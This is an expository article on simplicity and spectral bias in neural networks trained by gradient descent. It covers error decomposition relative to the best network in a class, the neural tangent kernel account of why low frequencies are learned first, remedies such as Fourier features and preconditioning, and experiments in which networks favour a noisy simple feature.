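# Simplicity and spectral bias in gradient training, and the gap to the best network an architecture allows

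## What "best in class" means and what training adds

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, trained in the usual way, to compute functions that are simple by some measure, even when the same network could have computed a more complicated function that fits the data equally well or better. Spectral bias is the related tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. Many researchers credit these tendencies with the success of very large networks on unfamiliar data. Others, whose work *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews, blame them for networks' reliance on misleading clues. Whether the tendencies help or hurt depends on what else the network could have computed.

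### A network, its weights and its model class

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's architecture is the number of units, how they connect and which fixed function they use. Training changes only the weights.

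*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a network's model class as the set of all functions it can express across the possible settings of its weights. A model with one input, one weight and one added constant can compute only straight lines, so no amount of training will make it compute a parabola. A network with millions of weights has an enormous class. The best in class is the member that scores highest on some stated measure, and the gap to best in class is the difference in score between that member and the trained network.

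Training needs a loss, a number that grows with the error on an example; the squared difference between output and correct answer is a simple one. The average loss over the training examples is the training loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, starts from random weights, draws an example at random and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on it:

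$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the function the network computes with weights $w$, $\ell$ is the loss, $x$ and $y$ are the input and its correct answer, and $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice each step averages over a small random batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps. The rule has no term for simplicity, so any simplicity in trained networks is a by-product.

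### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a learner's shortfall into three parts. Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a function $f$ on new examples from the same source as the training data. Four functions matter:

- $f^*$, the best function of any kind
- $f^*_F$, the best function in the model class $F$
- $f_n$, the member of the class with the lowest training loss on the $n$ examples at hand
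- $\tilde f_n$, the function the search returned

The excess error is then, on average over random draws of the training data,

$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f^*_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises because the class does not contain the ideal function. Estimation error arises because a finite sample represents its source imperfectly. Optimisation error arises because training stopped before reaching the lowest training loss. Suppose the ideal function gets 2 per cent of new examples wrong, the best function in the class 5 per cent, the function in the class with the lowest training loss 9 per cent, and the trained network 10 per cent. The network's excess error is 8 points, of which 3 are approximation, 4 estimation and 1 optimisation. The gap to best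 in class, measured on new data from the same source, is the sum of the last two, or 5 points.

A richer class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because more of its members can fit the sample by luck. A less precise search raises the optimisation error but leaves time to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet found that when computing time is the limiting factor and the functions are linear in their weights, stochastic methods such as SGD give the best results on new data despite being the worst at minimising the training loss.

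### Several members that fit equally well

For convenience, Bottou and Bousquet explicitly assume that each minimiser is unique, and the split depends on this. Only one function $f_n$ then has the lowest training loss, and the only remaining question about the search is how close it came to $f_n$. The assumption fails for large networks, where different functions can tie for the lowest training error. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that minimising training error doesn't settle which of these functions to choose, and that in deep learning SGD determines which one is selected.

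When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the starting weights can determine which set training finds. For example, the model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ can be trained on a single example with inputs (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fits it perfectly. The gradient of the squared error is always proportional to the inputs, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 2), while training that starts at (4, −2), where the output on the example is also 0, ends at (5, 0). Both models have zero training loss, but on the new input (1, 0) the first gives 1 and the second gives 5. If the true rule is $y=5x_1$, the second model matches it exactly, while the first has a large error on this input.

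Approximation error is zero here because the class contains the truth. But the split doesn't determine how to classify the difference between the two models. If $f_n$ is (5, 0), the first model's mistake is optimisation error, even though its training loss could not be reduced further. If $f_n$ is (1, 2), the same mistake is estimation error, even though another search found the right answer from the same data.

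The missing factor is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. For linear models started at zero, this bias is known exactly. SGD returns the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Deep networks have no comparably general theorem, but the choice of function still matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers that differed in the scale of their random starting weights. All of them exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. A well-tuned standard training recipe removed the spread.

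In the mildest case, gradient training picks among functions that tie on training loss. It can also settle on a function with a higher training loss than another member of the class. The optimisation term measures the size of this shortfall but does not explain why training ended at that function rather than another with the same loss.

### The best program a machine can run

The theory of artificial intelligence already has a standard for judging a limited system by what its limits allow. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the classical ideal of perfect rationality, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer can meet this ideal in an interesting environment, because working out the best action takes time. For example, a chess program that tried to find the perfect move by searching every line of play to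 the end would run out of time.

Their replacement moves the optimisation from actions to programs. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ the expected utility that program $l$ achieves on $M$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

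A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold a huge but finite number of different programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score in a chess tournament. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if it plays far from perfectly. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes how psychologists adopted this idea as resource-rational analysis, which explains human shortcuts and the errors they cause as good uses of limited mental resources.

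The definition carries over to networks quite directly. The architecture is the machine, a setting of the weights is the program, the source of the data is the environment, and utility is the negative of the expected loss. The bounded-optimal program is then the best in class, and perfect rationality corresponds to $f^*$, the best function of any kind. Estimation and optimisation error count against a network on this standard, but approximation error does not, since no setting of the weights could remove it. Russell and Subramanian also cared a great deal about how long a program takes to answer, but that part of their definition is not needed here because a plain layered network does the same amount of computation for every input.

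The definition takes the maximum over every program the machine can run, including those no practical search would find. Russell and Subramanian discuss learning for agents that work through a sequence of decision rules, and name two ways a learned agent can fall short: its rules may be worse than the best available, and its estimates of their quality may be wrong. They prove that the loss of utility is at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ with high probability, where $\epsilon$ bounds the first kind of error for each rule and $\epsilon_q$ the second. But the proof assumes a learning method that reliably comes within $\epsilon$ of the best rule in its class, and whether gradient training of a network does so is in doubt. Their learning algorithm was also outside the agent, and they leave open how the concept applies to an agent that includes its own learning.

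### Three measures, three different winners

"Best in class" depends on the measure, and three are in common use. The first is training loss. The second is in-distribution error, the expected loss on new data from the same source as the training data, written $R(f)$ in the formulas above. The third is error under shift, the expected loss on data from a source whose statistics have changed.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case that shows why the measures can disagree. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained to diagnose photographs of lesions learned to rely heavily on the ink. The following numbers are invented. Half the lesions are cancerous. At the clinic that supplied the photographs, the presence of ink matches the diagnosis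 95% of the time, and the shape of the lesion matches it 90% of the time. At a second clinic, doctors don't mark lesions. Three models from one class might then score as follows, with the error rate used in place of the loss.

| What the network relies on | Training photographs | New photographs, same clinic | Photographs from the second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of individual photographs | 0% | 20% | 30% |
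| Ink | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Shape of the lesion | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each network scores best in one column. The memorising network is best on the training photographs and mediocre elsewhere. The ink network is best at the first clinic but useless at the second, where the photographs contain no ink and it labels every lesion harmless. The shape network has the worst training score of the three but is best at the second clinic.

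The ink network is not a failure of training at the first clinic. If the two clues err independently, they disagree on 14 photographs in every 100, and ink is right on 9.5 of those while shape is right on 4.5, so no combination of the two beats following the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of case structural, because the best in-distribution predictor has to use a feature that will not be reliable elsewhere. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many predictors perform equally well in-distribution but behave differently under shift. If ink and shape had both matched the diagnosis perfectly at the first clinic, the data would not have favoured either, and the choice would have depended on the training method's inductive bias, or on details as arbitrary as the random seed.

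*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the general form by dividing the input into a part $x^c$, whose relation to the label is the same in both sources, and a part $x^s$, whose relation changes. A network that relies on $x^s$ is using a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

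*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift rise together almost linearly for many natural shifts, with clear exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool a classifier. A good in-distribution score is therefore decent evidence of good accuracy under many shifts, but it doesn't guarantee good accuracy under a particular one. Even when the data source stays the same, a network with high overall accuracy can do unacceptably badly on a small subgroup.

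### What counts as simple

The word "simple" needs the same care as the word "best". Researchers use at least six notions.

- Low frequency: the output varies slowly as the input changes. *SimBa* (2024) scores this by breaking the function into waves and taking their average frequency, weighted by strength.
- Few linear pieces: a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and fewer pieces means simpler.
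- Low rank: the weights, taken as a table of numbers, respond to only a few independent directions in the input, a tendency that *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) traces mainly through work on linear networks.
- Low sensitivity: small changes to the input seldom change the output much.
- Short description: few bits suffice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the bits needed to state the model to the bits needed to state the data with the model's help.
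- Quick to learn: gradient training reaches the function in few steps.

A function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. The function $\sin(1000x)$ takes nine or ten characters to write down, but it has a high frequency, needs many linear pieces to approximate and is very sensitive to its input. A landscape of gentle hills placed at random has only low frequencies but needs a long description. The function that copies a thousand inputs to a thousand outputs has a single linear piece but the highest possible rank. A sharp step has only three linear pieces but contains very high frequencies.

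Simplicity defined by frequency can mean two things. *SimBa* uses the frequencies of the function that the network computes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the frequencies of the picture, where low ones are broad areas of light and dark and high ones are fine detail, and measures how strongly the network responds to each. Description length depends on the encoding, so a function with a long description in one encoding can have a short one in another. Defining simple functions as those that are quick to learn makes simplicity bias nearly true by definition, unless someone can say in advance which functions those will be.

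Complexity measures disagree less in some settings. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that different measures correlate well for functions from strings of bits to a yes or no. For networks in general, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, judge that a broadly applicable measure is still missing. They propose one based on the degree of the polynomials that fit a network's output between pairs of data points. The tendency toward simplicity is also not universal. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes standard vision networks that learn complicated predictors even when a linear one fits both training and test data perfectly.

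Simple functions are also not always good ones. Classical learning theory connects the simplicity of a whole model class with success on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem exists for the simplicity of a single function, so a preference for simple functions is a substantive assumption about the problem at hand. In the two-weight example, the search from (0, 0) found the smallest weights that fit, which was the wrong answer for $y=5x_1$ but would have been the right one for $y=x_1+2x_2$.

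That example also shows the difficulty about optimality. The model at (1, 2) falls short of the best that two weights can express, because the class also contains (5, 0). But if the limits include the starting point and the update rule, (1, 2) is the best available, because the search could not have ended anywhere else. Should the bias of gradient training count as part of the bound under which a network is optimal, or as a departure from optimality?

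## Fitting a sum of sine waves: low frequencies first

Sine waves are a convenient test of gradient training because the right answer is known exactly and a large network can come very close to it. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) added up ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units to match the resulting curve at 200 equally spaced points. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that gives every weight its own step size, for 80,000 steps, each using all 200 points. Every 100 steps, they measured the amplitude of each wave in the network's output and compared it with the amplitude in the target.

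When all ten waves had the same height, the slow ones reached full height first and the fast ones last. Rahaman and colleagues then made the fast waves taller, with heights rising from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50, and the order stayed the same. A wave contributes to the squared error in proportion to the square of its height, so the frequency-50 wave made up about 26% of the error to be removed and the frequency-5 wave about 0.3%. The network could express the fastest wave, and fitting it first would have lowered the training loss far more than fitting the slowest, but training still fitted the slow waves first.

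Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias. They also found that randomly changing the trained weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones, which suggests that fitting high frequencies requires many weights to be set precisely together.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) independently made the same observation in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* and called it the frequency principle. Their simplest example appears in a follow-up, *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), where a network trained on sin(x) + sin(2x) first produces something close to sin(x) alone. The follow-up extended the claim to networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. These are frequencies of the function being learned, not of the image, so the finding doesn't by itself explain why classifiers rely on coarse visual features. A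 full frequency analysis of a function with hundreds of inputs takes too much computation, so Xu and colleagues either looked along a single direction in the data or compared a blurred version of the labels with what the blurring removed. Both methods showed that the networks learned low frequencies first.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) later found the same bias in larger, modern image classifiers. Changes to training that improved test accuracy on small photographs tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the examples, so lower frequencies are not better everywhere. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) cites spectral bias as a hypothesised core principle behind the success of deep learning.

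### Why high frequencies take longer

The standard explanation follows from what one training step does to the errors. Let $f$ be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples, $y$ the correct answers and $e=f-y$ the errors. With the loss $\tfrac12\lVert e\rVert^2$, a step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta J^{\top}e$$

where $J$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. If the step is small, the outputs change by $J\,\Delta w$, and the errors become

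$$e_{t+1}\approx e_t-\eta JJ^{\top}e_t=(I-\eta K)\,e_t,\qquad K=JJ^{\top}$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry for two examples says how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. Certain patterns of error across the examples, the eigenvectors of $K$, keep their shape under this update and only shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ loses a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its size at each step, so its size after $t$ steps is

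$$c(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,c(0)\approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,c(0)$$

The starting size $c(0)$ only multiplies the result, so a taller wave takes as long as a shorter one to reach a given fraction of its height. This fits what Rahaman and colleagues saw. The derivation assumes that $K$ stays fixed during training. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that this assumption becomes exact only as the network's width grows to infinity. In an ordinary network $K$ changes during training, so the formula is only approximate.

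$\lambda$ falls as the frequency rises because a step that raises the output at one input usually raises it at nearby inputs too. The steps add up when the error is a slow wave, since neighbouring points need the same correction, but largely cancel when it is a fast wave and those corrections are opposite.

Suppose $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/k^2$ for a wave of frequency $k$, and $\eta\lambda=0.01$ at frequency 1. Shrinking the error to 5% of its starting size takes $\ln(20)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is about 300 at frequency 1 and 30,000 at frequency 10. After the first 300 steps, 97% of the frequency-10 error remains. A larger step size can't remove the imbalance because it speeds up the fitting of every wave by the same factor. Once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2 for the lowest-frequency wave, the error in that wave grows with each step.

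Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, derived the eigenvalues for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. In this setting, the error patterns are exactly sines and cosines. The eigenvalues approach a $1/k^2$ decay at high frequencies $k$, but the eigenvalue at frequency 1 is larger than this rule suggests. Their formula gives the following numbers of steps, relative to frequency 1.

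| Frequency | Steps if λ is proportional to 1/k² | Steps from the exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 217 |
| 20 | 400 | 887 |

Basri and colleagues also trained real networks and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5%. The number of passes grew as $k^{1.94}$ for networks with one and five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. These results agree well with the theory, even though it describes none of the deep networks exactly. Very low frequencies took somewhat longer to fit than predicted, so the measured advantage of frequency 1 is smaller than the table's last column implies.

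The exponent depends on the number of input dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, the measured times grew roughly as $k^3$, and Basri and colleagues expect roughly $k^d$ on a sphere in $d$-dimensional space. Frequency 10 therefore takes about 1,000 times as long to fit as frequency 1 on the ordinary sphere, instead of 100 times as long, and would take about ten billion times as long when $d=10$.

### "Low frequency" depends on the inputs

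The sines and cosines in this account come from the evenly spread inputs. Rahaman and colleagues had already found a hint that the bias depends on how the inputs are arranged. They placed 1,000 points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network on waves that ran along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The bias weakened as the number of petals increased. The coordinates rise and fall many times along such a curve, so a function that varies gently across the plane can vary rapidly along the curve.

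Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) generalised this in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. They studied networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with starting weights tuned so that differences between inputs persist through the layers. In that limit, the NTK becomes proportional to a table of similarities between the network's final responses to each pair of inputs. If the inputs are moderate in size, this table is close to the table of similarities between the inputs themselves. Training then first learns the patterns along which the dataset varies most, its principal modes, so low frequencies come first only when they are the principal modes. The result covers smooth units such as sine and tanh in an idealised limit, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about any particular trained network.

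Experiments on finite networks partly support this. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained networks to solve Poisson's equation, which relates, for example, the load on a stretched string to the string's shape. The input is the load at each point of a grid, and the output is the shape. The correct map from load to shape is linear, so a network without nonlinear units can represent it exactly, and the best network in the class has zero error.

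For a model with a single layer of weights, Ainslie and colleagues show that the error at frequency $k$ shrinks as $e^{-\sigma_k^2t}$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of that frequency in the training loads. With smooth loads, for which $\sigma_k^2=k^{-4}$, the model learns frequency 10 10,000 times more slowly than frequency 1. With loads that contain all frequencies equally, it learns every frequency at the same rate. In a deep linear network trained for 12,000 steps, the loss likewise levelled off well above zero on smooth loads but reached machine precision, the limit of the computer's number format, on evenly mixed ones. The two runs used the same architecture, optimiser and target, so the difference came from the data.

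The data aren't the only cause, however, because networks with nonlinear units levelled off even on the evenly mixed loads. Ainslie and colleagues attribute this to error patterns that the nonlinearity creates and that shrink slowly, and in a standard layered network those patterns exist only because all the examples share the same weights.

Their measurements also complicate the usual way of detecting spectral bias. In the standard layered networks, the leftover error was about equally large at all but the lowest frequencies, and it reached this level at about the same time at each of them. The correct solution, however, weakens rapidly as the frequency rises. Suppose the leftover error is 0.0001 at every frequency, and the solution has height 1 at frequency 1 and 0.0001 at frequency 10, which is the rate of decline for smooth loads. The relative error is then 0.01% at frequency 1 and 100%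 at frequency 10, even though the network learned both equally fast.

An equal error at every frequency cannot explain the original sine-wave experiment. The fast waves there were at least as tall as the slow ones, so such an error would have made the slow waves look worst in the second version. It does weaken the evidence from images, because Xu and colleagues measured relative errors on datasets in which low frequencies dominate, and an equal error could have produced part of the order they saw.

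A component's weight in the loss also affects how well the network fits it. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes networks that build a solution from several components, each with its own weight. When the weights were nearly equal, the low-frequency components had smaller errors. When the first component counted about 55 times as much as the fifth, the weighting competed with the frequency effect.

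### Changing the order

If the inputs help to determine which frequencies a network learns first, transforming the inputs should change the order. One such transformation, Fourier input features, replaces a single input $x$ with many values of the form $\sin(wx+b)$, with the frequencies $w$ drawn at random. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) reproduces a well-known 2020 demonstration by Tancik and colleagues, in which a network learns a picture by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. The network produces a blurred picture from the raw coordinates but captures the fine detail when given Fourier features of them.

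Combette and colleagues give the eigenvalues for a simplified version. If the frequencies $w$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a wave of frequency $\omega$ has

$$\lambda(\omega)\propto e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=3$, frequency 10 takes about 245 times as many steps to learn as frequency 1. Widening the spread to $\sigma=10$ cuts the ratio to 1.6. Moving the centre to $\mu=10$ while keeping $\sigma=3$ reverses the order, and frequency 10 is learned about 80 times faster than frequency 1.

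A wide spread of frequencies lets the network fit fine detail, but a training example then has almost no effect on the outputs for inputs around it. When the frequencies are centred on zero, the similarity between two inputs 0.3 apart, which controls how much a step on one changes the output on the other, falls from 0.67 at $\sigma=3$ to 0.01 at $\sigma=10$. Choosing $\sigma$ well therefore requires some idea of how fine the real detail is.

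The other remedy leaves the inputs alone and changes the update. Gradient descent moves every error pattern at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. A preconditioned method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that compensates for these differences. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(\mu I+J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}e$$

where $\mu$ is now a damping constant. Jiang and colleagues show that an error pattern then shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$ instead of $\lambda$. Take eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, as for frequencies 1 and 10 in the worked example, and set $\mu=0.01$. The two rates become 0.99 and 0.5, so the frequency-10 wave needs about twice as many steps as the frequency-1 wave, instead of 100 times as many. With the damping removed, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, in which all patterns above a numerical cutoff shrink at the same rate.

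Jiang and colleagues tested this by fitting a sum of three sine waves, sampled at 100 points, with a small network of 80 hidden units. The errors at different frequencies fell at very different speeds under SGD but at nearly the same speed under Gauss–Newton. This advantage lasted only while the network stayed close to the fixed-$K$ approximation. In a second test, they trained networks to satisfy Poisson's equation on a square. This is called physics-informed training because the loss measures violations of the equation. The three solutions had one, two and three half-waves along each side. SGD and Adam made quick early progress, presumably by removing the low-frequency errors. Levenberg–Marquardt progressed more slowly at first but did noticeably better than Adam as the frequency rose. Each method had its own step size, so the comparison is between whole training recipes.

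The Jacobi method, an older solver for the same equation, works in the opposite order from a network. It stores the solution as values on a grid and repeatedly recalculates each value from its neighbours. This removes jagged errors within a few rounds, while broad errors persist. Xu and colleagues ran it on a Poisson problem whose solution mixed low and high frequencies. The high frequencies converged first, so the order evidently depends on the method used to solve the equation, not on the equation itself. They then trained a network for a while and passed its output to the Jacobi method to finish. When they timed the switch well, the combination was faster than either method alone.

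Faster fitting does not guarantee better predictions on new data. Jiang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. A generalised form of Gauss–Newton raised accuracy on unseen sums sooner than Adam, but it stalled at 45%, while Adam reached 100% with the same architecture. Starting with Gauss–Newton and then switching to Adam also reached 100%.

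### Whether more steps would close the gap

According to the formula $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, every error with a positive eigenvalue eventually vanishes. If so, a network that has learned only the low-frequency waves needs more training, and the gap between its training loss and that of the best network in its class is optimisation error that further steps would remove. This is approximately true for the ten sine waves on a line.

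The number of steps can be impractically large, though. If frequency 1 takes 300 steps and the time grows as $k^{10}$, frequency 10 takes three trillion. In a less extreme case from Ainslie and colleagues, a nonlinear network was trained on the evenly mixed loads, and about 60% of the error remaining at the end of the run lay in patterns shrinking by less than one part in 100,000 per step. At such rates, reducing those patterns to 5% of their size would take at least 300,000 more steps, or 25 times the length of the whole run, so whether to call this a plateau or slow progress depends partly on how long one is willing to train.

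Finite precision can stop progress altogether. The common 32-bit number format holds about seven significant digits, so a weight doesn't change if the update is much smaller than one ten-millionth of its value. Preconditioning helps only partly, because Gauss–Newton has to ignore eigenvalues below its cutoff to remain numerically stable, and the corresponding errors, typically at the highest frequencies, never shrink.

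An eigenvalue of exactly zero can mean that the network cannot represent that frequency at all. Basri and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network whose units have no added constants cannot represent waves of frequency 3, 5, 7 and so on around a circle. The resulting error is approximation error, and adding the constants removes it.

With noisy data, it is often better to stop training early. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart after adding high-frequency noise to the correct answers. At around the 200th step, the network had fitted the correct answers but little of the noise, and its error against the correct answers was lowest. Further training lowered the training loss but raised this error. Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the labels in a set of digits and also saw test accuracy rise and then fall during training. In Bottou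 and Bousquet's terms, the extra steps reduced optimisation error but increased estimation error by more.

However, early stopping leaves out fine detail as well as noise. In the worked example, stopping after 300 steps leaves 97% of the frequency-10 wave unlearned. This helps if the wave is noise, but if it is a real ripple in a fluid or a sharp edge in a picture, the final network lacks detail it could have represented.

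More training steps don't help when several functions fit the data equally well. Suppose the data are 20 points equally spaced around a circle. A wave with one cycle and a wave with 21 cycles pass through the same heights at all 20 points, so they have the same training error. In the fixed-$K$ approximation, a network whose output starts at zero ends at the perfect fit that requires the smallest total change in its weights, just as the two-weight model did. By this measure, a wave of height $c$ requires a change of $c^2/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, the 21-cycle wave requires 441 times as much change as a one-cycle wave of the same height, and about 99% of the final height goes to the one-cycle wave. If the true function has 21 cycles, the network reaches zero training loss but is wrong almost everywhere between the points, however long it trains. More data would fix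 this, as would Fourier features centred near the right frequency.

The same preference can help select the right function when the data don't determine it. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used small networks to compute correlation functions, which describe how measurements at different points of a physical system are related. They trained each network on a symmetry the function must obey, its behaviour near one end of the range and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, and most have no physical meaning, but in every example they tried, training recovered the physical function to within a few percent. They attribute this to spectral bias, because the physical functions were among the smoothest candidates. Networks of ReLU units, whose outputs have creases, were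 less accurate than networks of smooth units.

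## A noisy simple feature chosen over perfect complex ones

In the sine-wave experiments, each wave accounted for its own share of the error. After the network fitted the slow waves, the error in the fast ones remained and kept changing the weights until training removed it. In classification, by contrast, several features of the input can often predict the same label. For example, both colour and shape separate most pictures of swans from pictures of bears. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets of this kind, controlling how simple each feature was and how well it predicted the label. On one dataset, the trained networks misclassified about 5% of new examples, although the same architectures could have classified practically all of them correctly.

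### Linear features and slabs

An example in these datasets is a list of numbers, 50 by default, with a label of +1 or −1. Each number is a feature of one of three kinds:

- Linear: positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1. A single cut at zero separates them.
- Noisy linear: 90% of the examples follow the linear pattern, and the other 10% have a value between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever their label. A cut at zero gets the clear cases right and half of the ambiguous ones, so its accuracy is 95%.
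- *k*-slab: the two classes occupy *k* alternating bands, like stripes along a ruler. Seven bands need six cuts, and with those six cuts the feature predicts the label perfectly.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, whether or not it is noisy, while a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six. They randomly rotated the data before training so that no input to the network corresponded to just one feature.

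Randomising a feature in the test data shows how much a trained network depends on it. In these experiments, each test example took its value for the chosen feature from another example drawn at random and kept its other features. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on the randomised feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores it.

Shah and colleagues first tried features that all predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on one linear feature and many 5-slabs used only the linear feature. Randomising every slab at once changed neither their predictions nor their confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network used one linear feature and ignored 249 slabs. Networks given one 5-slab and many 7-slabs used only the 5-slab, so the preference is not only for straight boundaries over bent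 ones.

### Ninety-five per cent where a hundred was possible

None of this lowered accuracy on new data from the same source, because the linear feature was perfect. Shah and colleagues then built a dataset of 40,000 training examples, each with one noisy linear feature and 49 perfect 7-slabs. They trained six fully connected networks with SGD, trying 180 combinations of step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights) for up to ten million updates each. For each network they kept the combination that scored best on separate validation data.

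| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, linear feature randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 100 units | 98.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |
| 1 hidden layer, 200 units | 99.8% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 hidden layer, 300 units | 99.5% | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 hidden layers, 100 units each | 99.9% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| 2 hidden layers, 200 units each | 99.7% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| 2 hidden layers, 300 units each | 99.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

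When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained the same architectures on the slabs alone, with the same number of examples, test accuracy rose to about 100%. With the linear feature present, the best network in the class can reach at least this in-distribution accuracy, because it can give that feature no weight. Adding a helpful but imperfect feature to the data therefore created a gap of 5 to 6 percentage points between the trained networks and the best in class.

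The last column also rules out a compromise in which the networks used the linear feature where it was clear and the slabs where it was not. After randomisation, a tenth of the test examples have an ambiguous linear value. A network that used the slabs for those examples would get all of them and half of the rest right, for a score of 55%. The networks scored just under 50%.

A cut at zero on the linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, but the network with 99.8% training accuracy misclassified only about 80. Its accuracy on new data was 94.9%. If it got all the clear cases right, it got 49% of the ambiguous ones right, which is no better than chance. It had evidently memorised the ambiguous training examples, and Shah and colleagues also describe the networks as overfitting to the noise.

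In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, the approximation error is close to zero, and the optimisation error is small if measured by wrong answers on the training data. Nearly the whole gap is between functions that fit the training data almost equally well. More training steps would not help much, since the networks have few training mistakes left to correct.

Averaging several networks didn't help either. In a harder version of the task, where half of the linear values were ambiguous, a single network reached 75% accuracy. Ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes.

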